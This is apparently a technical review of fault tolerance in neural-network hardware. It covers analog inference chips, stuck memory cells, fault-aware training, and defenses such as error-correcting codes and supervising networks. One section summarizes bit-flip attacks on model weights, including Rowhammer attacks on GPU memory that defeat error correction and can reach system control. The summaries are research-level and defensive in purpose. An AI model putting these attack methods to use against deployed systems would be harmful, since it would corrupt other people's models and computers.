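Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have now run on an analog chip. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025) programmed the 7.1 million analog weights of ALBERT, a small language model, into 28.3 million phase-change cells, four per weight. All 12 layers share these weights, which lets the model fit on one chip but also repeats every programming error in each layer.

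On seven language-understanding tasks, the chip was on average 1.8 percent less accurate than the floating-point model. Hardware-aware fine-tuning improved accuracy by 4.4 percent. Drift reduced accuracy by roughly 5 percent over 30 days, and recalibration cut that loss to less than 1 percent. These results were measured on hardware, and the gain from training is smaller than most of the gains Rasch and colleagues found in simulation.

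Larger networks have run on analog hardware without such training. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) retrained a small keyword-spotting network for their chip. They did not retrain a speech model with 45 million weights, which they spread over more than 140 million cells on five chips.

#### Billions of weights, in simulation

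In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion parameters. They did not have the original training data, so they had each model generate text. A copy of each model then learned to match the original's predictions on that text while software added noise to the copy's weights and rounded its inputs and outputs to 8 bits.

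The noise was scaled to the largest weight in each output channel rather than in the whole layer, and a level of 2 to 3 percent worked best. Results improved as the training text grew from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), still less than 1 percent of the original training data. With simulated hardware noise, the models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights.

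Training with ordinary quantization did not make the models robust to analog noise. Büchel and colleagues explain that rounding always produces the same error for a given weight, so the network adapts to those particular errors, whereas analog noise differs between chips.

Retraining on billions of tokens takes a lot of compute, and Karfakis and Gupta show that much of the benefit may be available without retraining. In their method, software changes how the numbers are represented on the crossbar, and digital circuits undo the change afterward. Suppose four columns should output 8, 0, 0 and 0. A mathematical rotation can turn these into 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the converters need to cover only half the range and can use finer steps. A similar rotation spreads out large weights, which reduces the noise on all the other weights. The method also subtracts the average input, whose contribution software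 can calculate in advance.

Karfakis and Gupta compared their simulated accuracy with published results for hardware-aware training, after reproducing the earlier test conditions:

| Network | Unmodified | Hardware-aware training | Rotation and centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, phase-change memory | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet50, resistive memory | 58.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
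| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

Hardware-aware training still did better on both language models, especially the smaller one. But the alternative changes no trained weights and increases the number of operations by less than 1 percent. The similar results suggest that hardware-aware training gets much of its benefit from removing outliers, as clipping does, and less from learning to tolerate noise. Neither method's language-model results come from a physical chip.

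Li (2026) keeps a transformer's analog weights fixed and trains small digital add-on matrices to correct for the hardware and adapt the model to new tasks. This takes fewer resources than training the analog weights, but the matrices add 4 percent overhead to each layer compared with a fully analog design.

The way a model generates text also affects its tolerance to noise. Most language models produce one token at a time and cannot revise it, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) finds that diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, lose accuracy more gradually when their weights are noisy. It attributes the difference to these models committing to each token later, not to noise averaging out over the rounds.

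### Stuck cells

A cell stuck at high conductance can shift a weight by as much as W_max, whereas programming noise shifts it only slightly. In simulations by Rasch and colleagues, even the most sensitive network tolerated 0.27 percent of cells stuck at zero, and some recurrent networks tolerated 3 to 4 percent. Cells stuck at the maximum or at a random conductance did more harm. Having 0.02 percent of cells stuck in these ways, or about 52 weights in a full crossbar, noticeably reduced the accuracy of some large image classifiers.

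#### What the second cell can do

When a weight is the difference between the conductances of a positive and a negative cell, the working cell can sometimes make up for a stuck one. Suppose the negative cell is stuck at the maximum, 25 microsiemens. For a target weight of −12.6, engineers can program the positive cell to 12.4 and match the target exactly. For a target of +12.6, the positive cell would need to reach 37.6, which is above the maximum, so the closest available weight is zero.

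The same holds for all four cases of a single cell stuck at either end of the range. Each one rules out either the positive or the negative weights and leaves the other half intact:

| Stuck cell | Weights that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Positive cell at zero | Zero and negative |
| Positive cell at maximum | Zero and positive |
| Negative cell at zero | Zero and positive |
| Negative cell at maximum | Zero and negative |

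Engineers who know where the stuck cells are can therefore move weights to cell pairs that can still represent their sign. They can reorder a layer's output channels, for example, or store a whole column with its signs reversed and correct the result digitally. This works when stuck cells are rare. When a column has many, any arrangement will leave some weights in pairs that can't represent their sign. Using several pairs per weight also helps, because one stuck cell then affects only part of the weight, but it takes more area.

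#### Why average noise is poor preparation

Training with normally distributed noise almost never produces errors as large as those from stuck cells. When the noise has a standard deviation of 3.8 percent of W_max, an error equal to W_max is 26 standard deviations from the mean.

If just 0.14 percent of a layer's weights have such errors, each of size W_max, they add as much variance as programming noise adds across the whole layer. If 10 percent do, the variance matches that of 32 percent noise, four times the level at which Joshi and colleagues' network could no longer train to full accuracy. Raising the training noise alone is therefore not a solution for a badly defective array.

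#### Retraining around the defects

At high defect rates, the network has to learn which values each cell can still hold, as it does when trained for the known faults of one digital chip. Biswas, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training*, simulate memory that stores each bit of a 3- or 4-bit weight in its own cell, with low resistance for 1 and high resistance for 0. One stuck bit halves the number of values a weight can take. For example, if the bit with place value 4 is stuck at 0, a 4-bit weight can only be 0 to 3 or 8 to 11.

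Their method adds a penalty to the loss, shown here without a scaling factor for each layer:

total loss = classification loss + λ × sum over all weights of (w − nearest possible value)²

A weight that would ideally be 5.6 is pulled toward 8, because 4 through 7 are unavailable and 8 is slightly closer than 3. The other weights can adjust to compensate. The factor λ rises from 100 to 2,000 late in training, so the weights move freely at first and then settle on values that the hardware can store. Every four epochs, the software also replaces the affected weights with their nearest possible values.

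With 10 percent of bits stuck, about a third of 4-bit weights have at least one stuck bit. A 4-bit ResNet18 still scored 67.34 percent on ImageNet, 2.3 points below the floating-point version. A 3-bit network on CIFAR10 lost 1 point with 20 percent of its bits stuck. The penalty consistently beat the older approach of only substituting the nearest possible value. Biswas and colleagues also point out that in the EDEN experiments, which used no exact fault map, accuracy collapsed as the error rate approached 10 percent.

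The same framework handles cells whose resistance varies. The software multiplies each bit's place value by the measured deviation of its cell, and the penalty then pulls each weight toward the values this hardware produces. When the low-resistance cells varied with a standard deviation of 40 percent of their mean, ResNet18 scored 67.4 percent on ImageNet.

Both results depend on measuring every cell and fine-tuning the network separately for each chip. Rasch and colleagues consider that untenable for widespread deployment, so their training uses no information about individual chips.

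Magnetic memory, which also stores each bit as one of two resistances, would test the framework differently. Its two resistances typically differ by only a factor of two or three, whereas the phase-change cells of Joshi and colleagues cover a range of more than 100 to 1. A magnetic cell that stores a 0 therefore still passes a substantial current, and variation in that current would also change the weight. Biswas and colleagues modeled variation only in the low-resistance state, although they describe how to include the high-resistance state.

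## Training against bit flips chosen by an attacker

The errors discussed so far fall at random or where a particular chip has defects. An attacker who can flip bits in memory would choose the most harmful ones, and a few flips can be enough to ruin a network's accuracy. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced this kind of attack on networks with quantized weights. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which flipping 13 chosen bits, out of 93 million weight bits, reduced an 8-bit ResNet18 to random guessing.

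Random flips do far less damage than chosen ones. Stutz and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier without injecting any errors, using only a form of quantization designed to limit the effect of bit flips. Flipping about 220,000 of its 44 million bits at random raised the test error from 4.3 to 11.3 percent. In a network trained the same way, 160 chosen flips raised the error to 91.18 percent, slightly worse than random guessing among ten classes.

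Most random flips land on bits that matter little, and their effects partly cancel because some push the output toward the right label and others away from it. An attacker picks flips that all push the same way. If every bit flips independently with 1 percent probability, the chance that 13 particular bits all flip is 1 in 10^26. Many other combinations would do similar harm, but tests with random errors are still a poor guide to the worst case.

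### What the attacker can do

In the threat model of Stutz and colleagues, the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights, its gradients and how the chip stores its numbers. The attacker can flip up to ε bits in the stored weights, but at most one bit per weight, which simplifies the calculations. The attacker cannot change inputs or activations. This budget, ε, replaces the bit error rate p. A budget of 320 flips in 44 million bits is about 7 bits in a million.

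Stutz and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker stronger than real ones, because a network that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. In a real attack, only some memory cells will flip, and the attacker may not know the weights.

Some attackers want the network to fail on everything, while others want one specific mistake. *T-BFA* (2020) reports an attack on an 8-bit ResNet18 that labeled every test image of a hen as a goose after an average of 27 flips. Accuracy on other images fell from 69.2 to 59.5 percent, so the network still appeared to work. Robust test error does not capture this kind of damage well, because mislabeling one entire class in a ten-class task adds at most ten points to the error.

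### Training on the worst errors

Random bit error training, which flips new random bits at every step, lowers the average loss over many error patterns. Adversarial bit error training lowers the loss for the worst pattern within the budget:

minimize over w: the average over training examples of [ maximum over ṽ of L(f(x; ṽ), y) ]

Here w stands for the weights, f(x; ṽ) is the network's output for image x with the corrupted weights ṽ, y is the correct label, and L is the loss. ṽ may differ from the correct stored weights in at most ε bits, with at most one flip per weight. At each training step, software searches for the flips that raise the loss most, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss with those flips in place.

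Software cannot solve the inner maximization exactly, because a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights has about 10^1,780 possible sets of 320 flips. Training instead uses the worst set that a short search can find, and the search must be fast because it runs at every training step. The 2019 attack needed one to two seconds per round and more rounds for a larger budget. Stutz and colleagues developed an attack that takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds per round regardless of the budget, and they ran ten rounds per training step.

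Chosen errors also make training unstable, because they can raise the loss to between 10 and 100 times its normal value. Stutz and colleagues therefore added these errors only after the network had learned the basics of the task, and limited the size of the gradients. The results still depended heavily on the settings of the search used to choose the errors.

#### Results for different budgets

To test each network, Stutz and colleagues ran 80 searches with different settings and goals, using 100 images, and measured the damage on 9,000 others. The table gives the test error on CIFAR10 after the most harmful search. The last three networks also used weight clipping, which makes a network's decisions depend on more of its weights.

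| Training | No errors | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipping and random errors (p = 2%) | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipping and chosen errors (160 flips) | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

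Clipping and training on random errors provide most of the protection. Training on chosen errors is clearly better than training on random ones at only one budget, 320 flips, where it lowers the error by 7.6 points. At 160 flips, the budget used in training, and at 480, it is worse by less than a point, a difference that could be chance with 9,000 test images. At 640 flips it is better by three points, but neither network is usable.

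Training on random bit errors also helps against errors chosen by an attacker, partly because the training is so severe. At an error rate of 2 percent, about 880,000 bits are wrong at every step, and 110,000 of them are the most significant bit of a weight. A network that copes with this cannot depend heavily on a few weights, so an attacker has fewer good targets. Stutz and colleagues found the result surprising, because training on randomly altered images generally does not protect a classifier against images altered to fool it.

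The benefit of training on chosen flips varied with the task. On handwritten digits with 240 chosen flips, the error was 90 percent for networks trained with clipping alone, 81 percent when training also included random flips, and 42 percent when it included chosen flips instead. Aiming each search for flips during training at a random wrong label lowered the error further, to 31 percent. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, training on chosen flips gave the lowest error at 160 flips, 61 percent, but every network exceeded 96 percent at 240.

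Stutz and colleagues suggest that the gain on CIFAR10 was small because clipping alone already worked much better there than on digits, and because training on more than 160 chosen flips made the task too difficult for the network to learn well.

### The binarization defense

He and colleagues proposed a different defense, training the network with binary weights. In an 8-bit network, flipping the top bit can turn a weight near zero into one of the largest in the layer. A binary weight has only two possible values, of equal size and opposite sign, so no flip can produce an unusually large weight.

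The defense looked strong at first. An attacker needed 19.3 times as many flips to reduce a ResNet20 to guessing on CIFAR10 with binary weights as with ordinary 8-bit weights, and for VGG-11 the factor was 480.1. Stutz and colleagues report that the binary ResNet20 took 541 flips.

That count fell to about 35 within months. *T-BFA*, by some of the same researchers, describes an attack that pushes every image toward a single label. This does the same damage, since a network that always gives one answer is right on a tenth of the images, but it takes far fewer flips. The ordinary 8-bit network failed after 5.2 flips on average and the binary one after 35.5, so attacking the binary network still took about seven times as many flips. Binarization also lowered accuracy without bit flips from 91.9 to 88.2 percent. A looser version of the defense, which only draws weights toward two clusters, hardly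 helped, and that network failed after 5.6 flips.

*RA-BNN* (2021), which proposed an improved binary network, still described binarization as the most effective defense against the original attack. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), one sign-bit flip had almost no effect on the accuracy of a binary ResNet18, but two flips reduced it by 13 percent, three by 61 percent, and five by about 90 percent. Limiting the size of each error, as binarization does, therefore doesn't protect a network that relies on a few important weights.

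The number of flips a known attack needs is only an upper limit on what the best attack would need. A better search may need fewer, and testing one attack cannot show how many fewer. With 320 flips, the 2019 attack raised the error of Stutz and colleagues' clipped network to 24.96 percent, while the most damaging of the newer searches raised it to 60.76 percent. Their network with robust quantization alone seemed safe when the search aimed for any wrong label, with an error of 8.54 percent, but aiming for one chosen label raised the error to 91.18 percent.

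Adversarial bit error training has the same limitation. The 26.22 percent error at 320 flips is the highest that 80 searches found, and a future attack may cause a higher one. Zahid and colleagues could test every case of a single stuck channel, but there are too many combinations of bit flips to check them all. A defender can only try many different attacks, including new ones designed with knowledge of the defense.

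### Reducing the number of critical weights

*FAT-RABBIT* (Pourmehrani, Bahrami and colleagues, 2024) trains a network so that few of its weights have a large effect on the output, which leaves an attacker few good targets. It also uses an optimizer called M-SAM, which aims to make the network tolerate the large change that a single flipped bit can cause in a weight. Neither method needs extra hardware, and the paper's experiments showed robustness to bit-flip attacks.

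Training against bit flips chosen by an attacker has a goal close to what clipping achieves, and the history of binarization suggests how to evaluate this training. When no single weight is critical, the attacker has to find a critical combination of weights. The useful test is therefore an attack that searches for such combinations in the trained network.

Defenses against altered inputs do not protect a network from altered weights, and may make it more vulnerable to them. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits even when an attacker had slightly changed the images. They then set random weights to zero, in steps of 10 percent of the remaining weights, to imitate stuck-at-zero faults. The network lost accuracy sooner than an ordinarily trained one, and the gap became noticeable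 once more than 20 percent of the weights were faulty. They suggest, but have not confirmed, that training on altered images produces a finely adjusted boundary between classes, which missing weights distort.

They also removed between 20 and 80 percent of the smallest weights before the test, expecting the smaller networks to be more fragile. Pruning made no consistent difference. With 40 percent of the weights faulty, the unpruned network averaged 70 percent accuracy and the network pruned by 40 percent averaged 94 percent, but the network pruned by 80 percent did about as well as the unpruned one. The standard deviation across five runs was as high as 31 points, so only the broad trend is reliable. The faults were random, and an attacker choosing which weights to zero would presumably need far fewer faults to do the same damage.

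### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Attackers can produce such flips without physical access to the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of DRAM so often that neighboring rows lose charge, which flips bits the program has no permission to change. *T-BFA* used Rowhammer on an ordinary computer, where two flips made an 8-bit ResNet20 assign 89 percent of images to one class.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a graphics processor, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. A program sharing the card with another user's network could damage that network's weights. In each of five ImageNet classifiers stored in float16, flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight lowered accuracy to below 1 percent. One classifier fell from 80 to 0.1 percent, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 labels.

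The 8-bit networks of Stutz and colleagues tolerated hundreds of chosen flips, but they were never exposed to errors as large as those from a flipped exponent bit, so this tolerance does not extend to floating-point networks. The same reasoning applies to language models, which commonly use 16-bit floating-point formats. Memory fault attacks have targeted language software since at least 2021. Yao and Fan list one from that year, on machine translation, among their project's results in *Understanding and Taming Deterministic Model Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*.

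#### Error correction and its limits

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on error correction, which repaired every flip Lin and colleagues had produced because each affected a single bit. Error correction also slowed the A6000 by up to 10 percent and used 6.25 percent of its memory. The researchers warned that future attacks might get past it by flipping several bits at once.

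Later attacks got past error correction. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, describes work at the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech in which error correction slowed an attack but did not stop it. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto, including Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, published GPUThor, which defeats error correction on four NVIDIA workstation cards. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, it caused 387 double-bit errors that the card detected but could not repair. In two other cases, three bits flipped in one word, and error correction produced a wrong value without reporting a problem. In a stored network, this would corrupt a weight without warning.

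NVIDIA then recommended several measures together, which OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers, summarized for its members:

- turn on error correction
- turn on the hardware feature (IOMMU) that restricts which parts of the host computer's memory a graphics card can reach
- watch for memory errors and unexpected resets
- review which users share a card
- choose data center cards where security matters most

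OSG warned that neither error correction alone nor a driver update is a complete defense. The GPUThor researchers expect a complete fix to require new memory hardware. They found no flips in HBM, the memory that data center cards use, although The Next Web cites a report that a takeover may still be possible on the A100, an NVIDIA server card. As of the earlier study that Sims describes, nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

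Some of these attacks can also lead to control of the entire computer. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes one from 2026, GPUBreach, and GPUThor achieved this even with error correction on. An attacker with that control can replace the whole network, so training can help only while the attacker is limited to a small number of flips.

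## How fault-aware training compares and combines with other protections

Fault-aware training requires most of its extra work before deployment. Other protections often need extra memory, circuits or running time, but several work on a finished network without retraining, which matters to a company that bought its network or has already tested it for safety. Error-correcting codes recover the exact weights, whereas a fault-aware network computes with the faulty weights and usually still gives the right answer.

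### Limiting the range of activations

One of the least computationally demanding alternatives is to cap the values a network computes. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a tool called Ranger, which runs a fifth of the training data through a finished network and records the largest activation in each layer. It then adds a step that reduces any larger value to that limit.

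The caps have to cover more than the activation functions. Suppose one layer's activations never exceed 10 and the next layer's never exceed 1,000. A pooling step between them should output 2, but a fault changes that output to 1,026. If only the activation functions have caps, the error can spread to all of the next layer's channels, with values up to 1,000. Pooling can't produce a number larger than its inputs, so Ranger also caps the pooling output at 10.

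Chen and colleagues tested Ranger by flipping single bits in the results of a network's operations. In six image classifiers, Ranger cut the share of faults that changed the label from 14.92 to 0.44 percent on average. It added about 0.5 percent more computation without lowering clean accuracy. In two networks that steer a car, the share of faults causing a large steering error fell from 24.98 to 0.49 percent in one, but only from 20.42 to 7.35 percent in the other, which calculates its angle with a function that magnifies small errors.

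These tests assume that an error-correcting code already protects the memory and that at most one fault occurs per run. They also leave out the last layer, where a cap does not help because that layer's values are the scores themselves. The networks used 32-bit and 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which allow very large errors. Errors in an 8-bit activation are limited to a much smaller range, so a cap removes less. In DieHardNet, which computes in floating point, the cap contributed more than fault-aware training did.

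### Scaling weights before storage

A fixed-point format covers a set range in equal steps, however small the weights are. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) uses an 8-bit format that runs from −2 to 1.98 in steps of 1/64. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.1, the layer uses only 13 of the 256 available values. Flipping the second-highest bit then changes a weight by 1, which is ten times the largest weight.

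The remedy is to multiply every weight in the layer by a constant before storing it and divide by the same constant after reading it. The constant is 1.97 divided by the layer's largest weight, or 19.7 in this example. The flip still changes the stored number by 1, but the division shrinks the error to 0.05. An 8-bit ResNet50 scored 72.26 percent on ImageNet without errors. With one bit in 10,000 wrong, it scored 68.80 percent with this scaling and 14.38 percent in the baseline. The baseline is slightly unclear, because by the paper's formula its label would mean that its weights were already scaled to a maximum of 1.

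Much of the gain probably comes from correcting a wasteful number format. After scaling, the effective step in the example is 0.00079, almost exactly the 0.1/127 step of ordinary quantization with a separate step size for each layer. Networks that already use such quantization, like those of Stutz and colleagues, would gain little.

For floating-point weights, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh have to assume that the top exponent bit never flips. This is reasonable if every weight is smaller than 2 in magnitude, because that bit is then always 0 and the chip can ignore its stored value. A follow-up, *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024), replaces the constant with a nonlinear function. The network must be trained to work with that function, which took a few epochs for a pretrained ResNet18.

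### Sharpness-aware training

Some training methods aim to make a network tolerate any small change in its weights, without using an error model. Sharpness-aware training first moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient at that point, then uses it to update the original weights. This steers the network toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, but it needs two gradient calculations per step.

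*Memory Faults in Activation-sparse Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes fault-aware training to counter memory faults in quantized networks whose activations are mostly zero. This sparsity saves computation, but memory faults lowered the accuracy of these networks by up to 11.13 percent more than that of ordinary quantized networks.

Sharpness-aware training showed no benefit in a test on a floating-point network. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, trained a small network of 21,840 weights to read handwritten digits and counted the weights in which a single flipped bit could reduce accuracy by more than 10 percent. These made up 48.3 percent of the weights after ordinary training and 48.6 percent after sharpness-aware training. Their own method, which directly penalizes the curvature of the loss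 around the current weights, lowered the share to 38.8 percent.

The number format probably explains this result. A flipped exponent bit can change a weight so much that no flat region extends that far, whereas a flip in a quantized weight causes a limited error. Even the better method left 8,482 weights in which a single flip did serious damage, and SECDED would repair any one of those flips.

### Error-correcting codes hidden in the weights

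SECDED normally increases memory use by one eighth. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) avoids this extra memory by storing the check bits in weight bits that carry no information. In any 8-bit integer between −64 and 63, the two highest bits are equal (50 is 00110010 and −50 is 11001110), so one of them can hold a check bit. In each of nine ImageNet networks, more than 99 percent of the weights were in this range.

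A block of eight weights has 64 bits, and a SECDED code for 57 data bits needs seven check bits. The scheme therefore works if seven of the eight weights are small. To guarantee this, Guan and colleagues briefly retrain the network and clip the first seven weights of every block after each step. When the chip reads a block, it corrects any single error and then copies each sign bit back into the borrowed position. This takes only extra wiring around an ordinary decoder.

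With 0.1 percent of bits wrong, ResNet18 lost 73.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet without protection, 2.8 points with ordinary SECDED and 3.0 points with the hidden version. The retraining only made room for the error-correcting code and did not prepare the network for errors.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stronger code and no retraining. Its software flips bits in one layer at a time to find the layers that matter most. It protects the highest few bits of the weights in those layers with a code that can repair 12 errors per group, and hides the check bits in the lowest bits of the other layers. A ResNet18 that scored about 95 percent on CIFAR10 without errors still scored 93.06 percent at an error rate of 12 percent.

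That error rate applies only to the protected layers, which hold about a fifth of the network's weights. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the layers carrying the check bits stay free of errors. Each group has 48 data bits and 88 check bits. At a 12 percent error rate, the data bits contain about 6 errors on average, which the code can repair, but all 136 bits would contain about 16. The result therefore does not apply to a chip whose whole memory fails at that rate. Their circuit adds 0.41 percent to an accelerator's area, but it only detects errors and leaves the repair to software.

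In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) object that hidden codes do take extra memory, because designers of a small device could have removed any spare bits in the network and built a smaller memory.

### A second network that looks for errors

Cano-Páez and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and add a small one that checks its output, relying on the pattern that a classifier's scores follow for each label. In their example, a digit classifier with one flipped bit mistook a 5 for a 7. For a real 7, the label 6 normally gets the lowest of the ten scores, but in the faulty result it got one of the highest.

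To train the small network, they flipped random bits in the classifier's parameters, recorded its scores, and marked whether each answer was right. They used only images that the classifier got right without faults, so that the small network would learn to recognize the effects of hardware errors and not ordinary mistakes. The small network increased the number of parameters by 0.32 to 1.13 percent.

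Across five image classifiers, the detector judged 89.7 to 96.4 percent of the test cases correctly. It missed 4.6 to 8.6 percent of the wrong answers and raised a false alarm on 2.6 to 12.0 percent of the right ones. Half of the test cases were wrong answers, which are far rarer in use. If faults corrupt one answer in 100,000, even the lowest of these false alarm rates would produce about 2,600 false alarms for every corrupted answer.

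Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and repeating the calculation after an alarm. This is practical if false alarms are rare enough, and a device could also wait for several alarms in a row before reloading, since a damaged weight stays damaged until then. They present their method as a way to avoid the drawbacks of fault-aware training, which uses more energy and cannot protect an already validated network without changing it. The two methods would also work together, because a fault-aware network could keep giving usable answers until the reload.

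### What each protection needs

The table summarizes the costs and coverage of these methods, along with the conventional ones.

| Protection | Retraining | Extra memory | Extra computation or circuits | Errors it handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-aware training | Full run or fine-tuning | None | None | Errors similar to those in training |
| SECDED | None | 12.5% | Encoder and decoder | One wrong bit per stored word |
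| Triple modular redundancy | None | Over 200% | Over 200% | Any fault in one of three copies |
| Range restriction | None | Negligible | About 0.5% more computation | Very large activations |
| Weight scaling | None | One constant per layer | A division after reading | Flips in weights that use little of their format's range |
| Sharpness-aware training | Full run, two gradients per step | None | None | Small changes to weights |
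| SECDED in spare weight bits | Brief | None | Rewired decoder | One wrong bit per 64-bit block |
| Supervising network | Only the small network | 0.3–1.1% | The small network, and a rerun after each alarm | Detects wrong answers caused by damaged weights |

### Training combined with repair

Ma and Bloom tested fault-aware training directly against SECDED in networks with 8-bit weights, using the bursts of flipped bits described earlier. The networks have about 18,000 to 70,000 weights. In all six tasks they predict a quantity, such as California house prices, the remaining life of jet engines, or the heat at which boiling water stops cooling a surface properly. This is a hard test of fault tolerance because any error in the prediction counts, whereas a classifier is still right as long as the correct label keeps the highest score.

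Each training step runs the network four times: once intact, once with a quarter of the inputs set to zero, once with blocks of weights set to zero, and once with blocks of weights reversed in sign. The loss penalizes differences between the intact prediction and the damaged ones. The training damage deliberately differs from the bursts used in testing, so the network cannot adapt to the exact errors it is scored on.

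Training also prepares the network for a software repair step. A penalty pushes each row of weights, and each layer's sums before the activation function, toward a combination of 32 fixed cosine waves. A row of 200 unrelated weights would need 200 such waves, but since the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, training can usually find an arrangement that fits the 32.

#### How the repair works

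The waves give the software a way to estimate what a damaged number should have been:

1. Fit the 32 waves to the row, which gives a smooth approximation of it.
2. Give each number a score, the square of its distance from the approximation divided by the square of the row's largest value.
3. Leave the row alone unless its highest score is above 0.18 and more than twice the row's average score.
4. In a suspicious row, remove the numbers with high scores. The cutoff is 0.35 for weights and 0.25 for a layer's sums.
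5. Fit the waves again to the remaining numbers, and use the new approximation to fill the gaps.

The second fit is necessary because the damaged number distorted the first one.

By a rough calculation, the software can find a flipped sign bit but usually ignores a flip in the next bit. In a row of 200 weights, the 32 waves absorb about 16 percent of an isolated error, so the damaged weight differs from the approximation by about 84 percent of the error. Quantization sets the largest weight in each row to 127 steps. Flipping the sign bit moves a weight by 128 steps and gives a score of about (0.84 × 128/127)², or 0.72, well above the cutoff. Flipping the next bit moves it by 64 steps and gives a score of about 0.18.

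Ma and Bloom's measurements are consistent with this. Flipping a sign bit raised the share of rows the software flagged by 77 percentage points, while flipping the next bit raised it by 4. Lower cutoffs caught more of the smaller errors but also replaced healthy weights. One setting that caught about a quarter of the smaller errors raised the fault-free error by 6.6 percent, compared with 0.5 percent at the chosen setting.

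The software repair is most useful when a burst flips several bits of the same weight. SECDED can't correct a word with several flipped bits, but the software replaces the whole weight if the error is large enough to detect.

#### Results against SECDED

To compare the methods, Ma and Bloom plotted each network's prediction error against the share of flipped bits, using a logarithmic scale. They measured the area between this curve and the lowest fault-free error that any of the networks achieved, then divided it by the same area for the unprotected network to get a score. A score of 1 means the protection did not help, and lower is better. The table shows the median score over the six tasks.

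| Protection | Up to 1% of bits flipped | Whole range tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Range restriction (Ranger) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RedNet, a method for satellites | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| DieHardNet | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| SECDED on sign bits only | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| SECDED | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Fault-aware training and repair | 0.76 | 0.72 |

At low error rates SECDED is clearly better, because most damaged words contain only one wrong bit and the code restores them exactly. The combined method had a mean score of 1.11 in this range, which is worse than no protection. That mean is unreliable, though, because the unprotected network lost almost nothing on the jet engine task, and dividing by a tiny loss inflates the score.

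Over the whole range of bit-flip rates, SECDED removes almost none of the excess error, while the combined method removes over a quarter. Part of that range matters little in practice, because nearly all the networks are no better than untrained ones once 30 to 40 percent of the bits have flipped. The advantage is useful at rates of a few percent, where SECDED is no longer effective but the network trained for faults still works.

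Ma and Bloom also measured how many flipped bits a network could accumulate before its error rose by a set amount. For a 5 percent rise, the median gain over no protection was a factor of 2.04 with their method and 1.62 with SECDED. For a 50 percent rise, the factors were 1.96 and 1.07. At low error rates, this measure favors their method, while the first column of the table favors SECDED. The results differ because this measure compares each network with its own fault-free error and so ignores any accuracy lost in training.

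That loss was small on most tasks, with a median increase in fault-free error of 0.3 percent. On the heat task, however, fault-free error rose by 11.8 percent, so an engineer who could accept at most a 5 percent increase over the unprotected network would have to reject this one.

#### How much the repair adds

Turning on the repair in the same trained network reduced the excess error by an average of 23.4 percent. The gain was smaller when the full method was compared with a network trained on the same kinds of damage but without the cosine waves. It averaged 13.7 percent, with no gain on one task and 25.4 percent on another. This gain is smaller because the waves make a network somewhat less tolerant when the repair is off, and the repair must first make up for that loss. An engineer choosing between plain fault-aware training and the full method should therefore expect a gain closer to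 the 13.7 percent average.

The repair cannot help a network trained without the penalty that fits the weights to the waves. When Ma and Bloom removed this penalty but kept the repair, the average score over the whole range was 1.83, much worse than with no protection. The repair also takes time. If the software repairs the stored weights once every 256 runs, a typical layer needs 2.5 times as many multiplications for single inputs and twice as many for batches of 256. Repairing the weights before every single input would take about 130 times as many. These multiplication counts are calculated, and the experiments did not include repeated rewriting of the weights.

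#### Limits of the comparison

Software injected all the errors into the stored weights and biases, leaving activations, step sizes and SECDED's check bits correct. The results therefore do not cover faults in the arithmetic circuits. Keeping the check bits free of errors slightly favors SECDED, but not scattering the bursts puts it at a disadvantage.

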